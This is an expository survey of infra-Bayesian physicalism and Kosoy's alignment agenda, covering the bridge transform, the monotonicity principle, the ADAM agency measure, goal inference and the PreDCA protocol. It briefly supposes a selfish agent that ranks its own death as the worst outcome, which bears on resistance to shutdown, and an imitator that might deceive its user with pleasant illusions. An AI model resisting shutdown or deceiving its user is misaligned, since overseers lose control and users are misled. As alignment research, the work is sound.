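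### Hypotheses about physics and computation

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) removes the agent's inputs from the hypotheses and replaces them with two sets.

The first set, Γ, contains every possible combination of outputs for some list of programs. If the list has three programs and each outputs one bit, Γ has 2³ = 8 elements. Only one of them is mathematically correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs doesn't know which. Each element of Γ is called a computational universe. The programs can range from a multiplication to a simulation of a brain.

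The second set, Φ, contains the possible states or histories of the physical universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one may describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of quantum fields.

A hypothesis Θ is then a joint belief about Γ and Φ, expressed as an infradistribution. Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of utilities here, so Murphy maximizes expected loss. They represent the belief as a closed convex set of contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their weights may sum to less than 1. The set includes at least one proper distribution, and for every contribution in it, the set also includes all those with smaller weights.

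### The bridge transform worked by hand

A hypothesis Θ of this kind relates the outputs of programs to the state of the world, but doesn't directly specify which programs the world runs. The bridge transform Br derives this from Θ. It produces a belief about triples (y, α, x), where y is the computational universe, x is the physical state, and α is a set of computational universes that nothing in the physical world distinguishes from y. A small α means that physics reveals a lot about the programs' outputs. A contribution on these triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it passes two tests.

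1. In every triple with positive weight, y is a member of α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ. Replace each y with s(y), delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then drop α from those that remain. The result must belong to Θ.

The second test allows α to include an alternative output only if the hypothesis permits that output together with the same physical state.

Suppose the physical world consists of a lamp, and the list contains a single program, which outputs 1 if a certain enormous number is prime and 0 if it is not. The universe runs the program if α contains only one of the two outputs, but not if α is {0, 1}, because then the world would look the same whichever output was correct.

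In the first universe, the lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0, so the hypothesis permits only the pairs (1, on) and (0, off). The relevant triples are those in which the output is 1 and the lamp is on.

- If α is {0, 1}, we can replace 1 with 0. Since 0 is in α, nothing is deleted, and dropping α leaves the pair (0, on). The hypothesis forbids this pair, so the triple fails.
- If α is {1}, replacing 1 with 0 leads to deletion, and no weight remains. The empty contribution always belongs to Θ. Leaving the 1 alone gives (1, on), which the hypothesis permits, so the triple passes.

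The same argument applies when the output is 0. In every triple that passes, α has a single member, so the universe certainly runs the program.

In the second universe, the lamp is on whatever the output is, so the hypothesis permits both (1, on) and (0, on). If α is {0, 1}, replacing 1 with 0 gives a permitted pair, so the triple passes, which means the universe might not run the program. But the triple with α = {1} still passes, for the same reason as before, so the transform does not determine whether the program runs.

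A noisy lamp is an intermediate case. Suppose it is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0. Let a and b be the weights that a contribution gives to α = {0, 1} with the lamp on and off. If we replace every output with 1, the second test requires a ≤ 0.9 and b ≤ 0.1. If we replace every output with 0, it requires a ≤ 0.2 and b ≤ 0.8. So a + b ≤ 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove that this bound is exact. The highest probability that a one-bit program does not run is 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.

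The set α can also express less clear-cut cases. If a lamp is on exactly when two one-bit programs have the same output, the physical world reveals whether the outputs agree but not what either output is. If a program can output 0, 1 or 2, the world might reveal only whether the output is 0.

All this requires Knightian uncertainty about the outputs. Suppose a Bayesian hypothesis assigns each output a probability of exactly one half in the universe where the lamp is always on. Moving any weight from 0 to 1 would then raise the probability of output 1 above one half, which the hypothesis rules out, so α can never be {0, 1}. As Kosoy explained in the comments on the article, the transform of a Bayesian hypothesis more or less implies that every program is always running.

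The two tests look somewhat arbitrary, and Kosoy and Appel justify them mainly by the mathematical properties of the result. For instance, if some programs' outputs are functions of other programs' outputs, leaving out the dependent programs and calculating their outputs afterward makes no difference. Gergely Szűcs, who applied the framework to quantum mechanics, remarks that allowing every function s in the second test doesn't yet seem fully principled, because it ignores that Γ is made up of separate programs.

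### How the agent finds itself

The list of programs includes the agent's own source code G. For each history h, G(h) is the computation that returns the agent's action after h. The agent needs no bridge rule to locate itself, because it exists wherever the universe runs G, and its experiences are the histories on which the universe runs G.

Kosoy and Appel apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, then drop the physical states and average the results by the prior. The order matters because mixing the hypotheses first can erase the connection between a program's output and the physical world. If one hypothesis has the lamp match the output and another has it do the opposite, the universe runs the program under both, but an even mixture of the two would allow a lamp that is on half the time whatever the output is.

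To evaluate a policy π, the agent considers only the possibilities in which G acts as π prescribes, and takes the highest expected loss among them. Kosoy and Appel require G to follow π only on real histories, meaning those where the universe also runs G on every earlier part of the history. If they required it on every history, the agent would hold itself responsible for copies of G that somebody runs on a false memory, say of having won a lottery. It could then never trust its own memory, which it must do to learn. Kosoy and Appel also excuse the agent when its computer returns wrong results. They call this definition tentative because only one result supports it so far.

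An agent of this kind can use its own existence as evidence. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and the universe runs G with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. The agent can choose an action that reduces its loss by 1 if the first hypothesis is true, or one that reduces it by 2 if the second is true. Neither action has any effect if the agent doesn't exist, so the first action is worth 0.5 · 0.9 · 1 = 0.45 and the second 0.5 · 0.1 · 2 = 0.1. The agent therefore acts as if the hypothesis that makes its existence more likely were more probable. But a hypothesis under which the universe runs G on almost every history usually has little influence, because almost every history then occurs whatever the agent does.

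The camera causes no trouble, because a physicalist hypothesis in which a covered lens changes the laws of nature has to describe the lens. A selfish agent with AIXI's prior would need a great deal of data to learn physicalism, even though that prior includes every computable hypothesis. A Cartesian version of the physicalist prior would have to contain the agent's source code. That code is long, because an agent that does very well by the Solomonoff prior must have high Kolmogorov complexity, by a result that Kosoy and Appel cite. AIXI's prior therefore gives physicalism very little weight.

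To check that the new theory agrees with the old one, Kosoy and Appel translated ordinary infra-Bayesian laws into physicalist hypotheses. They proved that every policy keeps the same loss, provided that nothing in the environment simulates the agent. This condition excludes Newcomb's problem. If Omega predicts a selfish agent by running its code, the agent counts the simulation as one of its own experiences, and the simulated outcome can determine its loss. Kosoy and Appel think an agent with unselfish values could avoid this, but they left that question for later work.

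### Values that refer to computations

Since every hypothesis has its own Φ, a loss function can't refer directly to physical states. If an AI valued paperclips and came to believe that the world consists of quantum fields, it would need a rule for finding paperclips among the fields, which would be another bridge rule with the same defects as the first. Kosoy and Appel instead let the loss depend on the pair (y, α), the outputs of computations and which of them the universe reveals.

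To specify an agent that wants diamonds, someone must first choose a theory of physics that defines "diamond". A history full of diamonds then counts as real if the universe, whatever it is made of, runs the computations that simulate this theory and produce that history. The same method works for an agent that wants gliders, which are moving patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. Kosoy and Appel did not know how to treat theories of physics that involve chance. They suggest that human values are not so different from a wish for diamonds, with a "theory of people" implicit in our brains in place of a theory of crystals.

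The loss function is no longer defined in terms of anyone's sensors, so an AI could adopt its user's loss function even though the two have different bodies. When a commenter asked how this identifies the right ontology, Kosoy replied that IBP simply asserts that the correct one consists of computations and the facts about them that are physically manifest. Marcus Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, describes the underlying view as computationalism about existence, on which something exists if the universe runs a particular computation, anywhere and in any way. The universe runs 7 × 9 if anyone has ever entered it into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid. If the universe runs the computation of your brain as you are kissed in a thunderstorm, then you have been kissed, although it doesn't follow that anybody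 experienced kissing you.

No theorem supports this assertion, and it has consequences that many people would dispute. The set α records which results the physical world reveals, but not how often or where. A thousand identical copies of a person in pain therefore count the same as one. Someone who believes that a thousand are worse can't express this belief as a loss function of (y, α).

It is also unclear whether there is an objective fact about which computations the universe runs. If a hypothesis specifies a program's output, the bridge transform treats that output as physically manifest, so whether the program runs looks like a fact about the agent's knowledge. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the universe, so any output it has learned is physically manifest in the agent. They suggest looking for theorems under which physicalist agents come to agree. Alignment may depend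 on such theorems, because an AI and its user could share a loss function and still pursue different ends if they disagreed about which computations the universe runs.

### The monotonicity principle

In the universe where the lamp is always on, the transform allowed α to be either {0, 1} or {1}. In general, whenever Br(Θ) permits a set α, it also permits every smaller set that still contains y. So a hypothesis can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel's reason is that if we looked at the world in more detail, we might discover tiny features that depend on further computations, and a more detailed picture should narrow our beliefs without contradicting them.

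Combined with a worst-case rule, this restricts what an agent can want. Suppose a program computes somebody's suffering, and the loss is 1 if the universe runs it and 0 otherwise. If the lamp is always on, Murphy can choose α = {1}, so the loss is 1. If the lamp depends on the output, the loss is also 1. The agent is indifferent between the two universes and would do nothing to prevent the suffering. Now suppose the loss is 0 if the program runs and 1 otherwise. Murphy chooses α = {0, 1} where that is possible, so the loss is 1 in the first universe and 0 in the second, and the agent can act on the difference.

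In general, Kosoy and Appel prove that replacing a loss function with

L_max(y, α) = max L(y, α′), where α′ ranges over the subsets of α that contain y,

changes none of the agent's expected losses. L_max never gets smaller as α grows. One might as well require this of L from the start, and they call the requirement the monotonicity principle. Roughly speaking, running more computations can never make things worse.

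Kosoy explained the principle with an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The principle allows losses of 10 for seeing neither, 6 for red only, 4 for green only and 1 for both. The agent may prefer green to red, but it can't prefer seeing neither to seeing red, or seeing green alone to seeing both. It follows that the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome, and that adding a separate world can never be bad, whatever happens in it. For a selfish agent, the worst outcome is its own death, which is a reason not to build selfish agents that people might need to shut down.

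Kosoy and Appel construct a loss function for selfish agents that shows how this works with several copies. The agent's loss is that of its best-off copy, and if a copy dies early, its loss is that of the worst life that could have followed. Suppose one copy has a loss of 0.2 over its whole life and another has a loss of 0.9. The agent's loss is 0.2, so the second copy's misery doesn't add to it. If the first copy instead dies halfway through and the worst continuation of its life would have a loss of 1, the agent's loss rises to 0.9. Other loss functions also satisfy the principle, but none of them could count the second copy's life as worse than no life at all.

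Most people can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses, starting with the one they found most plausible.

1. Perfect physicalists obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists, and their preferences call for a theory of Cartesian agents in a physical universe.
2. The formalism is wrong.
3. Nobody can be certain that death is the end, so a preference for death over a terrible life may really be a belief that something else might follow.
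4. The principle is right, and we should accept its consequences.

The third response explains the preferences of someone who believes in an afterlife better than those of someone who doesn't. A commenter suggested that people evolved to hate some kinds of suffering intensely only because this usually helped them survive, and that a mind with unlimited computing power would never prefer not to exist. Even if this is true, an AI meant to serve people's goals has to serve the goals they actually have.

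Kosoy and Appel argued that the principle might do little damage in practice. An AI with a monotonic version of its user's values would choose wrongly between the end of everything and something worse, but it would face that choice only if something else had already gone badly wrong. It would also be too willing to create separate worlds, some good and others bad, though it would seldom have a reason to. But they noted that an AI that had to compromise between several users might create a separate world for each, and Alice's world might contain atrocities against copies of Bob. In a later review of the article, Kosoy still considered the principle the strongest objection to IBP, and said that every solution she knew "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

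### Ogren's repair

Ogren's 2025 article removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. He credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The original transform, which he calls liberal, becomes the first step of a conservative one.

1. Apply the liberal transform.
2. Keep only the contributions in which the sets α are as large as possible, so that the universe runs no more than the hypothesis requires.
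3. For every function s, add what results from replacing y with s(y) and deleting the triples in which s(y) is not in α.
4. Add all mixtures and limits of these contributions, and all contributions with smaller weights.

The third step prevents the agent from knowing the output of a program that the universe doesn't run. In Ogren's example, a belief can't include the fact that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the universe computes it. He calls beliefs that satisfy this condition computationalist hypotheses.

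If the lamp is always on, only the triples with α = {0, 1} remain after the second step. Under the conservative transform, the universe then does not run the program. An agent that wants to prevent suffering therefore has a loss of 0 when the lamp is always on and a loss of 1 when the lamp depends on the output, so it will disconnect the lamp if it can choose.

Much of the old structure remains. Beliefs still concern the sets Γ and Φ, and the loss still depends on (y, α) but no longer has to be monotonic. Ogren proves that the new transform always yields a computationalist hypothesis and can yield any of them. Applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, and mixtures of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist. The theory would be hard to make sense of if a universe could run one program only when a second outputs 0, yet not run the second. Ogren proves that this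 can't happen, at least when the second program has just two possible outputs.

Making a hypothesis more specific should never add possibilities to the transform's result. The old transform has this property, but the new one lacks it, as Ogren shows with a counterexample in a footnote. When the hypothesis is that the lamp is always on and either output is possible, the conservative transform gives the result that the universe certainly doesn't run the program. Ruling out the output 0 makes the hypothesis more specific, but the result is then that the universe certainly does run the program. An agent that started with the first belief and later worked out the output would find that it had been certain of something false.

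Kosoy and Appel anticipated this in 2021. They noted that keeping only the maximal contributions would be an easy way to escape monotonicity, but rejected the idea because it would spoil this property and so, they expected, the ability to learn "in some way". Ogren's version adds the third step, but the property still fails. He considers monotonicity resolved. The conflict with human preferences is resolved, but whether losing the property is acceptable depends on how a physicalist agent learns, and neither transform has a theory of that. Ogren calls this the biggest hole in IBP. Filling it would require defining regret for physicalist agents in a way that makes learning possible, and then proving bounds on it. He would also like a list of properties that only one bridge transform could satisfy, which would settle whether this is the right one.

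Ogren argues that IBP deserves confidence because it solves problems it wasn't designed to solve. Besides Cartesian privilege, he lists rewards that the agent never observes, the fact that an agent's own hardware is part of the world, evidence from one's own existence, and how to define when two agents have the same values. But most of these problems come from defining an agent by its inputs and outputs, so it is less surprising that dropping that definition solves them together. He also lists "mindcrime", in which an AI harms people by simulating them in detail. A physicalist agent can avoid this by reasoning about people in less detail, but only with the conservative transform, since a monotonic agent can't prefer that a simulation not run. Ogren adds that an agent too averse to mindcrime might be unable to learn.

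### A test on quantum mechanics

The definitions of IBP assume that the universe is in some state x, with probabilities over the possible states. Quantum mechanics does not describe the world this way. The Born rule gives probabilities for the results of any measurement, but in general no single distribution covers all possible measurements at once. Kosoy and Appel left open how to fit quantum mechanics into their framework, and Szűcs took up the question in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*.

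His agent consists of a policy and a memory tape of finite length, on which it records its observations and actions. The agent and its environment form one quantum system, whose state never collapses. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own policy. For each policy, the hypothesis assigns Born probabilities to every measurable quantity of the whole system but doesn't specify how the quantities are correlated. The bridge transform then determines which histories the universe runs the agent on.

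Szűcs compared the result with the Copenhagen interpretation, in which each observation makes the state collapse and only one history happens. The simplest hope was that the highest probability of a history's not happening would equal one minus its Copenhagen probability. He gives a counterexample, though the equality may hold in the limit as the number of available actions grows. It is also false in general that the universe runs only one copy of the agent, so the theory resembles the many-worlds interpretation, in which all outcomes happen in different branches. (The comparison has to use the probability that a history does not happen. Because of monotonicity, the highest probability that it does happen is always 1.)

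However, Szűcs proved a weaker theorem that bounds this probability above and below by functions of the Copenhagen probability. If an event is very unlikely by the Born rule, the highest probability that the agent never experiences it is close to 1, and if the event is very likely, that probability is close to 0. A policy's losses can also differ between the two interpretations, and the difference may never become negligible, because a single early step can affect everything that follows. The losses are asymptotically related if the agent can always get from any state to any other, which again rules out traps.

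The framework therefore reproduces the statistics of quantum mechanics approximately, without collapse and without treating some measurable quantities as more real than others. This modestly supports the bridge transform, since Kosoy and Appel didn't design it with quantum mechanics in mind. The result doesn't explain the Born rule, which Szűcs assumes from the start. Another result is hard to interpret. The universe can be more certain to run the agent on the first part of a history than on any continuation of that history, as if branches sometimes disappeared. Several of the proofs rely on monotonicity, and Ogren names quantum mechanics without it as a possible research direction.

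## Recognizing agents and inferring their goals

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (which Kosoy has since renamed Formal Computational Realism) lets an AI infer which programs the universe runs. Most of these programs, such as those a pocket calculator runs, are nothing like a user, so the AI needs a test for which programs are agents and a way to work out what each agent wants.

Every policy, a rock's as much as a chess champion's, maximizes some utility function, so finding such a function isn't enough to recognize an agent or infer its goal. For example, any policy is optimal, under any prior, for the utility function that is 1 if the agent does exactly what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise.

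### Why behavior alone does not reveal a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this difficulty into a general argument. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the AI already knows the person's policy completely, so it would learn nothing from further observation.

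Suppose Alice wins nearly all her chess games. At least four pairs are compatible with her policy.

1. She wants to win, and plays well.
2. She wants to lose, and picks her moves as if she wanted the opposite.
3. She wants nothing, and her planner produces these moves whatever the reward.
4. She wants to make exactly these moves, and makes them.

Any reward function is compatible with Alice's policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. An AI that tries to serve her without further assumptions may therefore do very badly. Everitt and colleagues proved that if the largest possible regret is 100, then for any policy the AI follows, some reward function gives it a regret of at least 50.

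One might expect Occam's razor to eliminate the silly pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it favors them. Every compatible pair is a description of π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The third and fourth pairs are hardly longer than that program. If the program has 1,000 bits, they might have 1,010. The first pair is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of Alice's moves are mistakes. The second pair is about as long as the first, since reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few bits. Simplicity therefore can't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any pair the shortest.)

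Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". They conclude that the AI can't derive everything it needs from observation and must also have normative assumptions about the reward or the planner. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

### Scoring how well a goal explains a policy

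Kosoy thinks one can ascribe goals to a policy after all. Instead of the shortest description of the behavior, she looks for a simple goal at which the policy is unusually successful. Her earlier score, for physicalist agents whose candidate programs come from the bridge transform, compares a policy π with random ones:

log₂(1 / Pr[a random policy does at least as well as π by U]) − K(U).

If one random policy in 2^40, or about a trillion, wins at least as often as Alice, the first term is 40. If describing the goal of winning takes 25 bits, the score is 40 − 25 = 15. Each additional bit of score doubles the probability that Alice has that goal, so a goal with a score of 15 is eight times as probable as one with a score of 12.

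The random policies have to come from random programs, which are more likely to be short than long. If a random policy instead picked each move at random from 32 possibilities, it would match Alice for 1,000 moves with a probability of 2^(−5000), so the goal of making exactly her moves would have a first term of 5,000. If a program of 60 bits describes her policy (a real one would need far more), subtracting the length of the goal's description would leave a score of about 4,940, and this contrived goal would easily score highest. But about one random program in 2^60 reproduces her policy, so with random programs the first term is at most about 60, and the length of the goal's description cancels it.

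*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* replaces this score with the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), which Kosoy tentatively defines as

g(π) = sup_{U, M} [ min_{π′} K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where π′ ranges over the policies that satisfy E[U | π′, ζ_M] ≥ E[U | π, ζ_M].

Here M is a universal machine and ζ_M is its Solomonoff prior. The first term is now the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as π, and the second is the description length of the goal and the prior together. ADAM takes the largest difference between the two terms over all goals and priors. For Alice, the calculation might look like this.

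| Goal ascribed to Alice | Shortest program that does as well | Cost of goal and prior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Making exactly her moves | 60 | 62 | −2 |
| Losing | 3 | 26 | −23 |
| Nothing (all outcomes are equal) | 1 | 3 | −2 |

If she wanted to lose, a three-bit program that resigns at once would do better than she does. A rock does nothing, whatever happens, and if a five-bit program describes that policy, the first term is at most 5 for every goal. Describing the goal of lying still would also take about 5 bits, so its score would be about 0.

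A given k-bit program has probability at least about 2^(−k), so the random-policy score can't exceed ADAM by more than a constant. Kosoy doesn't know whether the two always agree up to a constant.

ADAM includes the machine M because of a defect in an older measure. Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward under the Solomonoff prior, which makes AIXI the most intelligent agent possible. But their measure fixes the reward in advance, and its ranking of agents depends on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this dependence makes the measure "entirely subjective". ADAM lets each agent have its own goal and its own notion of simplicity, and subtracts the bits needed to describe them.

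ADAM rules out the odd explanations of Alice's play partly by assumption. It scores a policy only by how well the policy maximizes a goal, which excludes planners that aim to fail. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. The assumption is plausible, but it doesn't separate desires from systematic mistakes. Suppose Bob smokes and wishes he didn't. The goal of staying healthy takes 25 bits to describe, and the shortest program that achieves it as well as Bob does is 70 bits long. The goal of staying healthy while smoking takes 30 bits, and the shortest program that does as well at that is 80 bits long. Subtracting the goal's length from the program's gives scores of 45 and 50. The second goal scores higher, so ADAM includes smoking in what Bob wants.

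More information about Bob might reverse the order, because his policy includes what he would do if someone offered him a painless cure. Kosoy also wants to apply the score to more than visible behavior, and speculates that a version for metacognitive agents would treat some of a person's mental life as inputs and outputs. These additions give ADAM more evidence, but nobody has shown that they always lead it to the goal a person would endorse.

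### What is known about ADAM

AIXI has an infinite score if no program can achieve its goal as well as it does. If pressing the same button forever is optimal, a very short program does just as well, so the score is low. The score of a computable policy π is at most about K(π), because π is one of the policies that do as well as π. Kosoy therefore interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. There are computable policies with arbitrarily high scores for which nearly all the bits contribute.

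Measuring K on a different universal machine changes the score by at most a constant, but that constant could be hundreds of bits, so a score of 15 means little by itself.

Several questions about the score remain open. A short program can generate a policy with a million random bits by tossing coins. Such policies are very complex, but Kosoy expects most of them not to be agents. She conjectures that their average score is at most about the length of the program that generates them. She also asks how closely spaced the possible scores are, and how high the score of a small machine can be. A policy with 1,000 internal states takes roughly 10,000 bits to describe, but it is unknown whether scores can keep growing even in proportion to the number of states.

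A commenter found a more serious problem. A program that searches by brute force for the best policy can be very short. Suppose the search takes 300 bits and the goal takes 25. The program is then 325 bits long, so its score for that goal is at most 325 − 25 = 300, however well it performs. Making the search enormously deeper adds only a few bits to the program, since a short formula can specify a huge number.

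The same program limits the scores of weaker agents. If a chess player's policy contains ten million bits of knowledge, but a deep enough search wins as often, the first term for the goal of winning is still only about 325. The commenter's argument was heuristic, but Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said she expects the present definition to be only a toy model. A realistic version would replace K with a measure that also counts computing time and so assigns a high value to the brute-force search. Finding a suitable measure is part of the agenda's first problem, computational limits.

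### When two goals fit the same agent

Even when a policy scores high, more than one goal may explain it. If Carol leaves her umbrella at home, she may think rain is unlikely, or she may not mind getting wet. Her choices depend on the probability of each course of events multiplied by its utility, so they wouldn't change if we doubled the probability of every course of events in which it rains and halved the utility of each. Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that we should therefore expect to recover only the product of the goal and the prior.

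She simplifies the problem by assuming that the prior is known. The candidates for the agent's goal are then the utility functions whose difference in ADAM's formula is highest or nearly so. She doesn't expect a definite answer for a rock, but hopes for one as the score goes to infinity. In 2023 she conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions U₁ and U₂, then around every history there are numbers α > 0 and β such that

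U₁ = α · U₂ + β.

Two functions related in this way everywhere, with the same α and β, would rank all gambles identically, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit rank temperatures identically. The conjecture requires the relation to hold only locally, because changing a few rewards slightly may leave the best policy unchanged.

The conjecture is false as stated. Suppose AIXI never presses a certain button. We can change U₁ so that every history in which it presses the button has utility 0. The same policy is still optimal, but the two functions no longer agree on those histories. Kosoy accepted this when a commenter raised the possibility, and suggested four repairs:

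- let utility depend only on observations, not on actions;
- restrict the theory to a class of goals called instrumental reward functions;
- compare the two utility functions only on histories that the policy can produce;
- require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take.

She warned that the third might not be enough for an AI that has to act differently from its user, and that it was unclear how to extend the fourth to imperfect agents.

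The first repair also seems to fail. Suppose an agent sees a series of green and red lights, with k greens before the first red. Its goal could be U₁ = 1 − 2^(−k) or U₂ = 1 − 3^(−k). If pressing the left button always makes green more likely, an agent with either goal may do best by always pressing it. But no single α and β relate the two functions near an endless series of greens.

This matters when the agent faces a new choice. Suppose it can have exactly one green for certain, or a gamble with a 60 percent chance of endless greens and a 40 percent chance of none. The gamble is worth 0.6 under both functions, but the certain option is worth 0.5 under U₁ and about 0.67 under U₂. An AI that inferred the wrong function from the agent's button pressing would therefore choose the wrong option for it.

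The policy of always pressing one button is so simple that its score is low. A version of the conjecture that requires an infinite score might therefore still be true. The commenter who found the example suspected that this version would have the same problem but had no counterexample to it. Kosoy thinks some other version of the conjecture may be true.

### Superimitation

An AI that had inferred its user's goal would still need to pursue it better than the user does. Kosoy calls this superimitation, in which an imitator receives the policy of another agent, the original, and pursues the same goals significantly better. Most research on inferring rewards from behavior aims only to match the original, or to improve on it by removing random errors.

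The conditions for inferring the goal leave the imitator little room to improve on the original. Presumably the imitator can infer the goal exactly only if the original's score is infinite, but then the original is already optimal. If the score is finite, the original could do better, but errors in the inferred goal might outweigh the benefit of the imitator's greater skill. Solving the uniqueness problem would therefore not be enough. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers several ways to give the imitator an advantage.

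One option is to give the imitator more actions or observations than the original agent has, along with a rule that translates them into the original's. The imitator then maximizes the original's utility function as applied to the translated history. But if Alice wants to enjoy a concert, she doesn't get what she wants when the AI receives inputs that translate into those she would have while enjoying one.

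Alternatively, the imitator and the original could act side by side. The imitator would know the original's whole policy in advance, see everything the original sees and does, and maximize the original's utility. If that utility depends only on the original's observations, the imitator might do best by showing the original pleasant illusions. It is also unclear how an AI could observe everything a person perceives. Kosoy hopes that a theory of goals about the world, rather than about observations, would remove the confusion over whose experiences count. She still finds extra inputs and outputs a disappointing source of advantage, because an AI with no other advantage might be far less capable than its competitors.

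She prefers to give the imitator better computing hardware. Both agents would be metacognitive, but the imitator could run programs faster than the original, or run some that the original can't. A chess player who looks three moves ahead and one who looks twenty ahead might approach the same perfect play if both had unlimited time. The analysis could then use the limit in which both agents can run every computation, with the imitator approaching it faster. The original's goal would become exact in that limit, while the imitator would stay ahead at every stage before it. This is still a proposal, with no formal model of superimitation and no theorem that the errors in the inferred goal shrink fast enough.

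### Whether humans have goals to infer

All of this treats the user as an agent with a utility function, and many people object that humans are not rational or coherent enough to have one. Kosoy replies that people recognize their own irrational behavior as irrational, and usually change it once they learn about it, unless it is too minor to be worth the effort. She attributes such behavior to limited information and computing power, to errors that would vanish in the appropriate limit, or to noise, and not to what people fundamentally want. (She also suspects that much of the research on human irrationality doesn't replicate.)

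This reply works best for mistakes such as a miscalculated price. Bob may know how smoking affects him and continue anyway, and one would have to decide whether he does so out of weakness or preference before calling it an error.

*There are no coherence theorems* disputes the argument that, because of supposed coherence theorems, any sufficiently advanced AI can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Kosoy's proposal doesn't depend on that conclusion. ADAM can give an incoherent agent a finite score, although a lower score gives less reason to trust the inferred goal.

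Others object that a person may consist of several agents, or may want different things at different times. Kosoy allows that the theory might need to be extended to cover this. But she thinks the parts might cooperate so well that they act as one agent, and she prefers to understand the simple model before complicating it.

She also argues that alignment is a normative problem. Anyone who calls an AI "safe" or "good", or asks which AI people should build, assumes that people have more or less definite values. This assumption can be useful without being exactly true, just as physicists can speak of the sun's center of mass although nobody can say precisely which particles belong to the sun.

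The argument is effective against someone who wants an aligned AI but denies that humans have any values to align it with. It doesn't establish that those values are precise enough for a powerful AI to maximize. Two utility functions that fit a person's life equally well might recommend very different futures, whereas including or excluding some gas at the edge of the sun hardly moves its center of mass. Kosoy doesn't expect philosophical argument to settle the matter. She wants to develop the theory, compare it with cognitive science, and see what it implies in the cases people find confusing.

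## The alignment protocol, from PreDCA to Physicalist Superimitation

Even a perfect method for inferring an agent's goals doesn't determine whose goals an AI should pursue. The universe contains billions of people, as well as animals, other AIs and perhaps aliens, and many of them might pass a test for agency. In 2022, Kosoy proposed a protocol for finding the right agents, called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). It uses the bridge transform to identify which programs the universe runs, and a score for agency to find the agents among them and infer what they want.

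Suppose Alice has just switched on an AI. She sits at its terminal, reads what it prints and types replies, while a camera films her. Bob works in the corridor outside. One of the AI's hypotheses describes this scene. Another describes the same scene as a simulation on a computer that belongs to Mallory, who wants to influence what the AI does. The AI can't tell the two apart from what it observes.

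The AI treats what Alice types only as evidence about what she wants, not as a reward or a command it must obey. It therefore has no reward signal to tamper with.

### Precursors

Let G be the AI's program and H another agent that exists under a hypothesis Θ. H is a precursor of G under Θ if there is some policy σ such that the universe would not run G if H followed σ. Alice is a precursor because she could have left the AI switched off, and so is Bob, because he could have cut the power to the room. In the simulated scene, Mallory is a precursor too, since he could have used his computer for something else. (Under the original bridge transform, a hypothesis can never establish that a program does not run, so "would not run" presumably has to mean "might not run".)

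The test excludes agents that the AI creates. Without it, the AI might build a robot with an easily satisfied goal, put it at the terminal and serve it instead of Alice. The robot exists only if the AI chooses to build it, and the AI looks for precursors without assuming anything about its own policy. The hypothesis therefore doesn't establish that the universe runs the robot's program, so the robot can't qualify as a precursor.

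Kosoy worried that the definition might have serious conceptual holes, and she pointed out one. Suppose Θ specifies that Alice certainly switches on the AI. Assuming that she doesn't then rules out the whole hypothesis, so the test gives no answer. If Θ instead leaves this completely open, Murphy can always choose that she doesn't switch it on. The AI's policy then doesn't affect the worst case, so the hypothesis doesn't influence the AI's choices.

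One possible solution is for Alice's decision to depend on how she expects the AI to behave, much as Omega's does in Newcomb's problem. An AI with a policy she would accept can then be sure that it will exist. Kosoy also proposed a "soft counterfactual", which replaces Θ with a mixture of all the vaguer versions of Θ in the prior. Some of these don't specify what Alice does, so part of the mixture is consistent with her leaving the AI off, and one can rescale and examine that part. Kosoy gave no proof that this finds the right precursors.

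### Classification and assistance

Far too many agents pass the test for precursors, including Alice's ancestors, a cat that could have bitten through the power cable, and distant aliens that could have invaded Earth. The 2022 protocol therefore uses a classifier to sort the precursors into three groups.

- Humans are benign, and the AI serves them.
- Animals, earlier AIs and other nonhuman agents in the AI's ordinary past are irrelevant, and the AI ignores them.
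- Agents like Mallory, who simulate the AI in order to steer it, are malign. If a hypothesis contains even one of them, the AI discards the whole hypothesis.

The classifier could use each agent's score, the computing power available to it, whatever people know about other AIs, and a rough model of the human brain. It would only have to catch at least one malign agent in most of the simulation hypotheses, weighted by their prior probability. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building the classifier, because that requires knowledge from outside computer science.

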